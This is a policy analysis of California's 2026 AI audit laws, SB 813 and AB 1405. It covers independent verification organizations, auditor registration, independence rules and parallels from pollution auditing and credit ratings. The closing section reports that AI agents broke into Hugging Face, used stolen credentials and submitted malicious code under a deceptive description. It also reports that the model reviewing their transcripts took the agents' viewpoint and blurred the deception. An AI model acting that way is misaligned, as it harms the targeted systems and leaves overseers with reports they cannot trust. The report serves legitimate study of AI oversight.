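# Does California's 2026 AI Verification Framework Favor Incumbents and Secrecy?

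## What did California enact, and who would check AI systems under it?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on the outside review of artificial intelligence, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, on September 9, 2026. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, directs a state agency to recognize independent verification organizations (IVOs), the statutory name for organizations with demonstrated skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling a certain kind of AI audit.

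Both laws regulate the reviewers, but neither sets a safety standard for AI models or lets the state hold back a release. Critics objected in the same month that the arrangement would favor large, established AI developers because developers would buy the review privately and the results would stay confidential. No IVOs or registry exist yet, so this objection is a prediction about how the two statutes will work.

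The governor's office described the two laws as first-in-the-nation safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, counts California as the third state with a framework of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia.

### What an AI audit checks

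An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and is done by someone outside the team that built the system. Some audits look at what the system does. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave an early example in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of the bill for a July hearing. In the 1980s American Airlines extended its flight-booking program to other airlines, and an audit found that the program put American's own flights at the top of every search, even when they took longer or cost more.

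Other audits examine the company. The auditor determines which procedures the law requires and whether staff follow them, much as a financial auditor checks who has to approve payments.

The difference matters most in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025), a set amount of computing power brings a developer under the law, and annual revenue above $500 million brings fuller disclosure duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing how it handles specified high-risk situations. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and their workers have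 whistleblower protection. An earlier draft would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, with the results going to the Attorney General. The final law dropped that requirement, so SB 53 does not require any outsider to confirm that a developer follows its own framework.

Suppose such a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for skill at cyberattacks before release. A controls auditor would ask for the test records and check who approved them. A risk assessor would have the model attack practice networks and judge how dangerous it is. A developer with perfect records may still have built a dangerous model if the promised test was weak.

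SB 813 and AB 1405 both use the term "covered AI audit" for an examination of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. SB 813 defined the term more broadly until late in the session. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the audit would have tested whether the system itself met the state's minimum requirements, including those for safety and reliability, before lawmakers replaced this with the wording about controls. IVOs judge how dangerous a model is, and they must have shown that they can assess an AI system's risks and choose sound measures for doing so.

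### GovOps, IVOs and registered auditors

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which also houses the state's Department of Technology, runs both schemes. Under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), GovOps must decide what applicants have to submit, what qualifies an AI auditor for designation as an IVO, and when a designation may end. Applicants will have to document their qualifications and name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The criteria must cover at least the applicant's technical staff, how it assesses risk, and its independence from the companies it reviews.

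GovOps must consider existing standards, including ones that AI companies have published. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature.

IVO status is a mark of recognition, and SB 813 does not require it for assessing AI risks. A group that already tests models for dangerous abilities can continue without applying. Universities, nonprofits and companies are all eligible.

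Registration under AB 1405 is closer to a license, since from January 1, 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without it. Getting onto the registry looks easy, going by the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor pays an annual fee and sends GovOps:

- its business name and contact details;
- any relevant certifications it holds;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
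- a description of its services, in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies.

Auditors do not have to pass an exam or have a minimum amount of experience. The requirements apply later, to how they conduct the audit. For instance, the audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. GovOps may also adopt further professional standards.

The two categories overlap, and the line between them is unclear. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Yet section 8898.4 does not require an IVO to do compliance audits in order to register with the agency. The most likely reading is that an IVO that only assesses risk can stay off the AB 1405 registry, while one that also sells covered AI audits needs both designation and registration. GovOps may have to clarify this in its rules.

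### One developer, two reviews

In 2029, with both schemes running, a developer about to release a new general-purpose model might want an IVO to assess it. GovOps would have posted its criteria online and designated a few IVOs, and the developer would choose one and sign a contract with it. That contract would matter a great deal, because SB 813 does not prescribe which risks the IVO examines, how much access to the model it gets or what the finished assessment looks like. The IVO may charge market rates. It would run its tests, presumably with the methods it named in its application, and tell the developer what it found.

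The developer then decides what to do. SB 813 does not block a release after a bad result or grant state approval after a good one. GovOps must also post a notice that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. The audit could have one legal effect. If someone later sues the developer over harm from the model, the court may consider that the audit followed a standard identified under SB 813, but that fact cannot settle the case.

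Some months later the same developer wants outside confirmation that it complies with SB 53. That calls for a covered AI audit, since the question is whether the company has the controls it needs to comply with a state law, and only a registered AI auditor may do the work. The auditor has to make sure that it has no disqualifying ties to the auditee (the company under review) and would not be marking its own earlier work. It then carries out the audit by widely recognized industry standards, so far as suitable ones exist. At the end the auditee receives a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed AB 1405. The report must also contain:

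- the scope and objectives of the audit, and its results with the supporting documentation;
- for each deficiency, where appropriate, the measures that would reasonably address it;
- whether the auditee has adopted and kept to its internal safety standards, so far as they fall within the scope;
- the limitations of the audit, including material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor.

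If a developer denied an auditor access to important records, the auditor would therefore have to record this. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting evidence for at least ten years. AB 1405 does not require the developer to carry out the recommended fixes, so any duty to do so would have to come from SB 53. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's reporting and independence rules instead of AB 1405's, provided the report covers the required subjects.

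### Voluntary, unless another law requires an audit

The developer in this example chose both reviews. Under section 8898.4 of SB 813, a company may build, release and run an AI system in California without ever engaging an IVO or undergoing a covered AI audit. AB 1405 adds no mandate either, since its rules cover only who may do such audits and how. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* wrongly suggests that the developer had no choice.

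Section 8898.4 limits only SB 813, however, so other laws can require audits, and one already does. On September 10, a day after signing the two audit laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on companion chatbots, which are AI programs that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators that let children use these chatbots must undergo independent child safety audits. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe Adam's Law as the only American law that requires such audits for companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, and say most of its new duties start on July 1, 2027. Some large AI developers may therefore face a compulsory audit before the registry opens.

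The people who do those child safety audits may have to register under AB 1405 from 2029, depending on how one of its exceptions is read. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines a child safety audit in nearly the same way as a covered AI audit, except that it concerns compliance with Adam's Law rather than with state law generally. On the definitions alone, then, these auditors would have to register. But AB 1405 exempts audits under other laws that become operative before "the effective dates of this chapter." If that phrase means January 1, 2029, when registration becomes compulsory, the child safety audits come first and are exempt. If it means the start of 2027, they probably are not.

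Earlier bills help explain why the legislature wrote rules for auditors before requiring many audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July that drafts of SB 53 and several other California bills had contained AI audit mandates, but none of the mandates had become law. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups, writing against AB 1405, had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent," without standard procedures or a framework to govern auditors' conduct. The committee inferred that this gap, more than any lack of interest in audits, was the main obstacle. If the committee was right, SB 813 and AB 1405 are groundwork, and a later legislature could add an audit requirement to SB 53 without first deciding who counts as an auditor.

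### The timetable

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for GovOps to produce the IVO application requirements, designation criteria and suspension procedures |
| No fixed date | GovOps designates the first IVO |
| At least 12 months after designation | An IVO sends its first annual report to GovOps and the Legislature |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for GovOps to open the auditor registry; the ban on unregistered covered AI audits begins |

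SB 813 requires GovOps to have rules for choosing IVOs by the start of 2028, but doesn't require it to have chosen any by then. If the agency takes until then to write the rules and spends six months on the first applications, the first IVO would start work in mid-2028, and the Legislature would get its first report in mid-2029 at the earliest. Until 2029, anyone may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering.

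### Earlier versions of the bills

SB 813 had two earlier designs. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described a bill under which the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have given the developer a defense against lawsuits over injury or damage. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

By January 2026 the bill had dropped the certifiers and the liability defense. *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) described their replacement, a California AI Standards and Safety Commission that GovOps would establish. By June the plan had moved the commission to a different agency and given it seven members. The members would write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs, which the Assembly committee called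 "super-auditors," would have judged systems by the advanced standard. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI.

The legislature then removed the commission and both levels of standards, and made GovOps responsible for designating IVOs. The state thus gave up its plan to write its own AI safety standards. GovOps will instead write criteria for reviewers, drawing on standards that others have produced. The Senate agreed to the final version on August 30 by 37 votes to none. Some accounts of the law describe the commission anyway. In mid-September, for example, the bill-tracking site GovBuddy still showed a summary of the commission directly above the enacted text, which does not create one.

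AB 1405 changed less, though one amendment widened it considerably. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version that would have required auditors to enroll from 2027, and only for audits required by state statute. The enacted law starts in 2029 and covers any audit of state-required controls, so even a developer that volunteers for such an audit will have to hire a registered auditor.

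## What exactly did the critics argue in September 2026?

The objection to California's framework combines several complaints, and few people made all of them in print in September 2026. Two journalists raised the complaint about payment in the week before Newsom signed the bills. Complaints about secrecy, or about an advantage for incumbents (AI developers that are already large and established), are much harder to find. Most other commentators that month either welcomed the laws or criticized them for other reasons.

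### Two articles before the signing

In a short opinion column on September 4, *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Reed Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, questioned whether anyone could oversee AI at a reasonable cost. His example was an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies bill for their models, and OpenAI paid for them.

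Albergotti took the figure mainly as a sign of how expensive oversight had become. He wrote that frontier models are now so vast that people need other AI models to analyze them, and that METR had looked into only one incident. He also expected laws like SB 813 to go out of date almost immediately, and he wanted rules from people willing to be wrong and change course. He did not discuss whether reviewers would publish their findings or whether large developers would gain an advantage over small ones.

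A day later, Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, raised a different concern about the same $400,000, which was who had paid it. Alina Maria Stan's news article for the technology site The Next Web cited Semafor for its description of the bill. The subheading said that OpenAI had supplied the credits for the inquiry into its own agents, while Europe had appointed 60 independent experts in June. The comparison with Europe suggests that a government could choose the experts itself.

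Stan added that METR had used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. OpenAI therefore supplied both the investigators' main tool and the means to run it. This second kind of dependence would have remained even if METR had paid full price.

METR's investigation is evidence of how one comparable review got its funding, but METR was not acting as an IVO, and California's IVOs may work differently.

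### What other commentators said

Among the articles on the signing, Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* came closest to a complaint about incumbents. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the laws, which it called "well-liked by the AI industry." The tone was skeptical, but Gizmodo did not explain how either company would benefit. Their support alone is weak evidence that the laws favor incumbents. A company may back a law because it will burden smaller rivals, because it expects a stricter one otherwise, or because it wants the safety benefits.

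BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association, had nearly the opposite worry. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that California was adding a separate regime while national and international AI standards were still developing. BSA's concern was fragmentation, and the remarks MLex quoted do not mention confidential findings. In the headline of *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, on the website Gadget Review, de Boer noted that the laws "Don't Ban or Audit a Single Model Yet." If that is a criticism, it is that the laws do too little.

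MLex reported that week that the Trump administration was facing criticism for keeping secret the details of a voluntary assessment scheme promised in a June executive order. MLex did not report a similar complaint about California.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the framework was a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits." She also thought businesses would find it easier to learn which assessors they could hire. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit." Neither raised secrecy or incumbency in the remarks that the two outlets published.

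Sen. Jerry McNerney had tried to answer the worry about independence in advance. His office described a framework in which IVOs would "remain independent from the entities they assess." He and the critics agree that independence matters, but they dispute whether a reviewer can stay independent when the developer pays it.

### Where the coverage was wrong

Several of these accounts differ from the enacted text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces together with the bill's recent history.

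| What the coverage said | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Albergotti called SB 813 a new law on September 4. | The bill reached Newsom on September 8, and he signed it on September 9. |
| Albergotti and Stan described a framework for testing frontier models before release. | SB 813 covers any AI system or model and has no rule about testing before release. |
| Stan wrote that GovOps must certify IVOs by January 1, 2028. | GovOps must have its requirements, criteria and procedures by then. It has no deadline for designating an IVO. |
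| Stan wrote that the Assembly concurred in amendments on August 30. | The Senate concurred in the Assembly's amendments. |
| Gizmodo and de Boer credited the legislation with an AI standards commission. | The legislature had removed the commission before the final vote. |
| CIO Dive described IVOs as assessing compliance with state law. | IVOs need expertise in assessing risk, and SB 813 does not require them to do compliance audits. |

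The error about frontier models affects the argument about incumbents, but the dates and the mix-up between the two chambers do not affect anyone's argument. SB 813 defines AI broadly enough to include, for example, a hiring program sold by a company with ten employees. If the bill covered only frontier models, nearly all of its auditees would be large companies and there would be few startups to disadvantage. Correcting the error therefore strengthens the argument about incumbents.

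The mistake about certification makes the framework seem closer to operating than it is. The framework cannot affect competition between developers until GovOps designates the first IVO, which may happen after January 2028.

Gizmodo's reference to a commission that the law doesn't create would also lead readers to expect a public body to write AI safety standards. The law instead requires GovOps to consider existing standards, including AI companies' own. Critics who fear that large developers will shape the rules therefore have a somewhat stronger case under the real law than under the one Gizmodo described.

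SB 813 also addresses part of Albergotti's complaint that such laws freeze a solution in place. It contains no tests or risk thresholds that could become obsolete, and it directs GovOps to review its criteria regularly and revise them as the technology changes. His complaint applies better to the timetable, since GovOps has until 2028 to produce the first criteria.

### The argument in five steps

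The following is a reconstruction of the full argument, and not a quotation from any one critic:

1. The developer selects its reviewer.
2. The developer pays that reviewer.
3. The findings stay private.
4. Established companies can best afford such review, and they have the most influence over how it works.
5. The framework therefore favors established companies.

Premise 1, a claim about the law, is largely right. GovOps decides who becomes an IVO, but SB 813 gives it no power to assign one to a particular developer. An insurer or a big customer could in principle also hire an IVO, but the IVO would still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or see internal records. In most cases, then, the developer will probably choose the IVO.

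Premise 2 also starts from the law. SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. A foundation or a customer could also pay. Payment is a concern only if it affects the reviewer, so the argument relies on an unstated claim that reviewers go easier on clients who pay them and might hire them again. An IVO could follow the ban on result-based fees and still want the company to rehire it.

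Premise 3 mixes law with incentives. SB 813 neither requires nor forbids an IVO to publish its assessment of a model, which leaves the matter to the IVO's contract with the developer. Developers have good reason to announce good results and keep bad ones quiet, so selective publication is more likely than the prediction that "the findings stay private." It may also be worse for the public than complete silence, because people would see the good results and have no way to count the bad ones.

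The idea that findings stay private may come partly from AB 1405. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported that a 2025 draft of the bill let auditors disclose an auditee's confidential information only with the auditee's written authorization or under listed exceptions, including a court-enforceable subpoena and an official inquiry from a government regulator. Lawmakers were therefore considering confidentiality early on, but what auditors may disclose now depends on the enacted text.

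Premise 4 contains two claims, and each needs its own evidence. The claim about cost is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. METR's $400,000 gives a rough sense of why people worry, since it is 0.08% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53 imposes its fuller duties, but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earns $2 million. However, METR was investigating a break-in by AI agents, and a routine assessment of a small company's product could cost far less.

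The METR case also suggests an advantage for large developers that neither journalist explicitly stated. OpenAI paid in credits for its own models, which presumably cost it less to provide than the listed price. A startup that builds its product on another company's model would have to buy the same computing at the going rate. If future reviews depend as heavily on AI models as METR's did, large developers may be able to pay for those reviews at a discount.

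The claim about influence has some basis in the law, because a company with thousands of engineers can spare one for GovOps's working groups more easily than a company with five. But the law does not reserve places in the working groups for large companies, and its list of groups that GovOps may consult includes startups. Whether incumbents dominate will depend on whom GovOps invites and who attends.

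Premise 5 is a prediction, and it does not follow from the other four. IVO review is voluntary, so a startup that cannot afford it can go without. The startup loses out only if review brings an advantage. Customers might insist on review, for example, or a court might give weight to a completed audit. A later law could also make review compulsory, which is roughly what Bogen and Gluck expect. The argument that incumbents benefit is therefore weakest for the framework as enacted, and it would grow stronger with each new reason to get reviewed.

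### Which parts stand without the others

Payment and secrecy do not have to go together. Companies listed on American stock exchanges pay their financial auditors, yet investors can read the auditor's opinion. A government could also pay for AI reviews from taxes and keep every result secret. Accepting premise 2 therefore does not commit someone to premise 3, and a duty to publish would fix only the problem described in premise 3.

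The cost problem could also arise if the state chose the reviewer, paid it and put the full report online. Developers would still have to collect records, answer questions and give staff time to the review, which is easier for a large company. Premise 4 could then be true even though the first three were false.

Secrecy alone does not favor incumbents either. A confidential report protects a startup with a dangerous model as much as it protects OpenAI or Anthropic. The public loses in both cases because it cannot see what the reviewer found. An advantage for incumbents would have to come from something else, such as people trusting a well-known developer's word but requiring a startup to show its results.

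The complaints about independence and incumbents partly conflict. Strict, thorough reviews will probably be expensive, so large companies will afford them more easily. But if reviewers are lenient because they want repeat business, their reviews may be quick and cheap enough for startups too. Both complaints could hold if a few prestigious reviewers charged high prices and still went easy on their clients.

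## Can a reviewer chosen and paid by the developer be independent?

In client-pays review, the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Financial auditors normally work this way, so the arrangement does not rule out honest findings. But it gives a reviewer reasons to go easy on a client, even without a bribe. SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the most blatant ones, such as a fee that depends on the result. Developers can still pick a lenient reviewer, decide whether to rehire it and limit what it examines.

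### How a review can become biased without bribery

Suppose an IVO earns a third of its income from one developer. Its tests show that the developer's new model is better at cyberattacks than the developer expected, and the evidence would support calling the risk either moderate or high. The developer has said nothing about the wording, but the contract is up for renewal in the spring, and everyone at the IVO knows the developer would prefer "moderate".

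Letting developers choose their reviewer can bias results even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five IVOs use different tests, and one happens to use tests that most models pass. Developers who want a good result will hire that IVO. The strictest IVO will lose customers and may have to close or relax its tests. The typical assessment then becomes more favorable.

A developer can also influence a review by choosing its scope. If it suspects that its model is dangerously good at hacking, it can commission an assessment of biological risks only. The report may be accurate, but it will miss the main danger.

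The developer can also influence reviewers by controlling their access. A reviewer that embarrasses the developer this year may see fewer unreleased models and internal records next year. This pressure does not depend on payment, so it applies to charities and volunteers too. Individual reviewers who hope to work for the developer also have a reason to be agreeable.

However, IVOs also have a reputational incentive to be strict. A developer buys a review partly to convince customers, insurers or courts, and an assessment from an IVO known for leniency would not convince them. The strength of this incentive depends on whether those audiences can tell lenient reviewers from strict ones.

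### SB 813's rules for IVOs

SB 813's main independence rules are in section 8898.1, which GovBuddy reproduces. Most of them bind IVOs only indirectly. GovOps must consider whether an IVO meets them when it develops its designation criteria, so their force will depend on what the agency writes. The sentence about payment, however, directly restricts what IVOs may accept.

An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, but only at "reasonable market rates." This rule should stop a developer from buying goodwill by paying $5 million for $500,000 worth of work. It does not clearly set a minimum, so an IVO might compete by charging very little and testing very little. GovOps may also have trouble applying the rule at first, since no established market will exist when the first IVOs open.

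An IVO may not accept terms that make a payment, or its size, depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report or a contract that promises more work next year if the model passes, but not an unspoken expectation of more work. SB 813 sets no limit on how often an IVO may assess the same developer or on how much of its income may come from one client.

The conflict-of-interest clause covers identifying and managing conflicts, which is weaker than a duty to avoid them. An IVO must ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgment, but SB 813 does not list any prohibited relationships. A company could apparently advise a developer on making a model safer and then, as an IVO, assess that model's safety. GovOps could prohibit this in its criteria.

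IVOs should also have "no operational or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates, so a developer could not use an IVO whose managers it appointed. SB 813 does not define operational dependence. It could also cover an IVO that can only run its tests on the developer's own AI models, since that IVO arguably depends on the developer for its operations.

The same paragraph calls for the IVO to be free of the developer's control in reaching conclusions or making recommendations. It suggests contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't say what they should contain. A good contract might stop the developer from dismissing the IVO midway through a review because of its early findings. But the clause doesn't cover the scope of the review, so a developer could ask the IVO to assess only biological risks without violating it.

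### AB 1405's rules for covered AI audits

AB 1405 has more detailed rules. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, a registered AI auditor may not conduct a covered AI audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. Auditors also may not evaluate systems or controls that they materially designed, built or ran for the auditee. This stops them from advising a developer and then assessing the same work, which SB 813 seems to allow.

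While taking part in an audit, a person also may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee. An audit firm may not assign anyone to the audit who worked for the auditee in the previous 12 months and had a material role in what the audit covers.

The 2025 version of the bill, preserved in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee within 12 months of completing an audit. The enacted law lets an auditor start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit is finished. This rule keeps a pending job offer from influencing the audit, but the hope of a later offer could still influence it.

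The 12-month bar might have led some of the few people who can audit advanced AI systems to refuse the work, because it would have closed off jobs with major employers for a year. The draft also had to override a California law that generally protects people from contracts restricting where they can work.

Other changes loosened some rules and tightened others. The 2025 version prohibited any financial interest in the auditee apart from the audit fee, so a single share would have disqualified an auditor. Under the enacted law, it is arguable whether small holdings disqualify an auditor. The law also narrowed the restriction on former employees, which originally applied regardless of their role. But it added a ban on auditors evaluating their own work and an explicit mention of business ties.

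Lawmakers did not intend to stop an auditor from auditing the same company more than once. The original wording of AB 1405 would have done so, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this unintended in its April 2025 analysis, and the bill's author agreed to amend it. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a supporter, described the bill as a starting point. It had a modest aim for the financial rules, which it told the committee "should hopefully prevent egregious manipulation of audit results."

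Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead of AB 1405's independence rules. Those rules include California's accountancy law and the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which requires independence and objectivity, so accountants still face independence requirements. But accountants who follow them are also exempt from any further professional standards that GovOps adopts. If the agency brought back the 12-month employment bar by regulation, it apparently wouldn't apply to them.

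The following table sets the possible sources of bias against both laws.

| Source of bias | IVO risk assessment (SB 813) | Covered AI audit (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Fee that depends on the result | Barred | No explicit bar, but probably a prohibited financial interest |
| Hope of repeat business | Open | Open |
| Choice of a lenient reviewer | Open among designated IVOs | Open, though auditors must follow suitable industry standards where they exist |
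| Narrow scope | Open | Open, but the report must state the scope |
| Limited access | Open | Open, but the report must state material gaps |
| Hope of a job with the developer | No specific rule | Negotiation barred during the audit only |
| Reviewing one's own advice | No specific rule | Barred |

### Risk assessments outside AB 1405

AB 1405's stricter rules may never apply to an IVO that only assesses risk. Such an IVO can probably stay off the registry, because it isn't clear that risk assessments, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, count as covered AI audits.

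Such an IVO could still choose to register, since AB 1405 counts anyone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party as an AI auditor. But registering would do little to close the gap, because most of AB 1405's duties, including the rules on job negotiations, former employees and self-review, are tied to a covered AI audit. An IVO could be bound by these rules while auditing a developer's compliance in March but not while assessing the same developer's model in June. The duties to stay independent of the auditee and to obey GovOps's additional standards are worded more broadly, but even these may apply only during a covered AI audit.

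Some risk assessments may still count as covered AI audits because they examine a process that state law requires. For example, a developer may promise in its SB 53 framework to test whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, and an outsider may then review how it runs those tests. An outsider who runs new tests on the model is probably not examining a required process. AB 1405 is even less likely to cover assessments of products from startups outside SB 53, since they have no such framework.

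The gap therefore exists on the most natural reading, but GovOps can close most of it. SB 813 directs GovOps to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and GovOps could copy AB 1405's independence rules into them. If it does not, the person leading a model assessment could apply for a job at the developer during the assessment, unless the IVO's own policy prohibited it.

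### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice and payment of auditors can matter. Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample had 473 plants. They left 240 under the usual system and changed four things for the other 233:

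- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit for 73% of the plants, which would make them look compliant without looking suspiciously clean, while the colleges found readings in that range at only 19%.

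Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Average emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them, so better auditors cannot explain the improvement. This is encouraging because some psychologists have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with their clients cannot be impartial at all, yet new incentives changed much of the reporting without a change of people.

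The old system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a limit California does not have.

Low fees were part of the problem. Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The experiment paid auditors an average of 45,000. A rule like SB 813's, which allows payment at reasonable market rates, might not have helped, because the market rate was the 24,000 rupees that plants were already paying.

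California adopted none of the four changes. Its ban on result-based fees addresses a related problem. But Gujarat's auditors had a reason to please a plant even when their fee was fixed, because the plant could hire someone else next time. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, which would let an investigator check their work later, but it does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests. SB 813 might hinder a bonus for accuracy, because the payment would depend partly on what the IVO had found.

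How far these results apply to AI is uncertain. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also cautioned that other industries might respond differently. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and the regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, so plants had a strong motive to buy a clean report. A California developer can skip the review instead. But leniency would probably be harder to detect in AI, because a second measurement of smoke soon reveals a false one, whereas two competent IVOs may disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is.

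### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have at different times charged investors and the companies that issue bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) gave the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. The difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers too. S&P raised its ratings only for issuers that were likely to pay high fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

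*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. If so, S&P's ratings may have risen because they were based on better information. Something similar could happen with AI, because a developer may show more to a reviewer it has hired than to one it hasn't.

Recent evidence is less reassuring. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade borrowers whose interest costs rise when their rating falls, especially if those borrowers were among the agency's most profitable clients. This rating inflation continued despite the threat of legal trouble, even after Moody's and S&P had settled with the American government over inflated ratings of mortgage investments, which *Credit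 Rating Inflation* (2025) links to the financial crisis.

Borrowers can also collect several ratings and use the most favorable. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that officials at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, were worried about companies doing this for private loans. SB 813 would not stop a developer from hiring two IVOs and showing customers only the better assessment.

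Perhaps the closest parallel to a confidential AI review is a private rating, which only the issuer and a few investors can see. American life insurers' holdings with such ratings have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, according to Institutional Investor. Bloomberg Law's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that Columbia Business School researchers concluded these ratings systematically understate risk. KBRA, a rating agency with a commercial interest in the matter, challenged the finding in *Private Credit*. Issuers usually pay for public ratings too, so if the Columbia researchers are right, payment alone cannot explain the difference between the two, and confidentiality may make the bias worse.

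Making someone else pay does not guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research finding that investor-paid ratings were biased in favor of the paying investors' positions. The bias was smaller for companies with more sophisticated investors. An insurer that hired an IVO could also prefer a particular answer.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

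METR's inquiry into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face shows how a reviewer can depend on a developer without charging it. The investigators wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits, both in line with METR's standard policy. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI.

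The investigators needed the credits because there was so much evidence, including more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, to read most of it. That model was more closely connected to the attack than Stan reported, because it powered about 5% of the attacking agents. An unreleased research model powered nearly all the others.

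This affected the quality of the work. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out.

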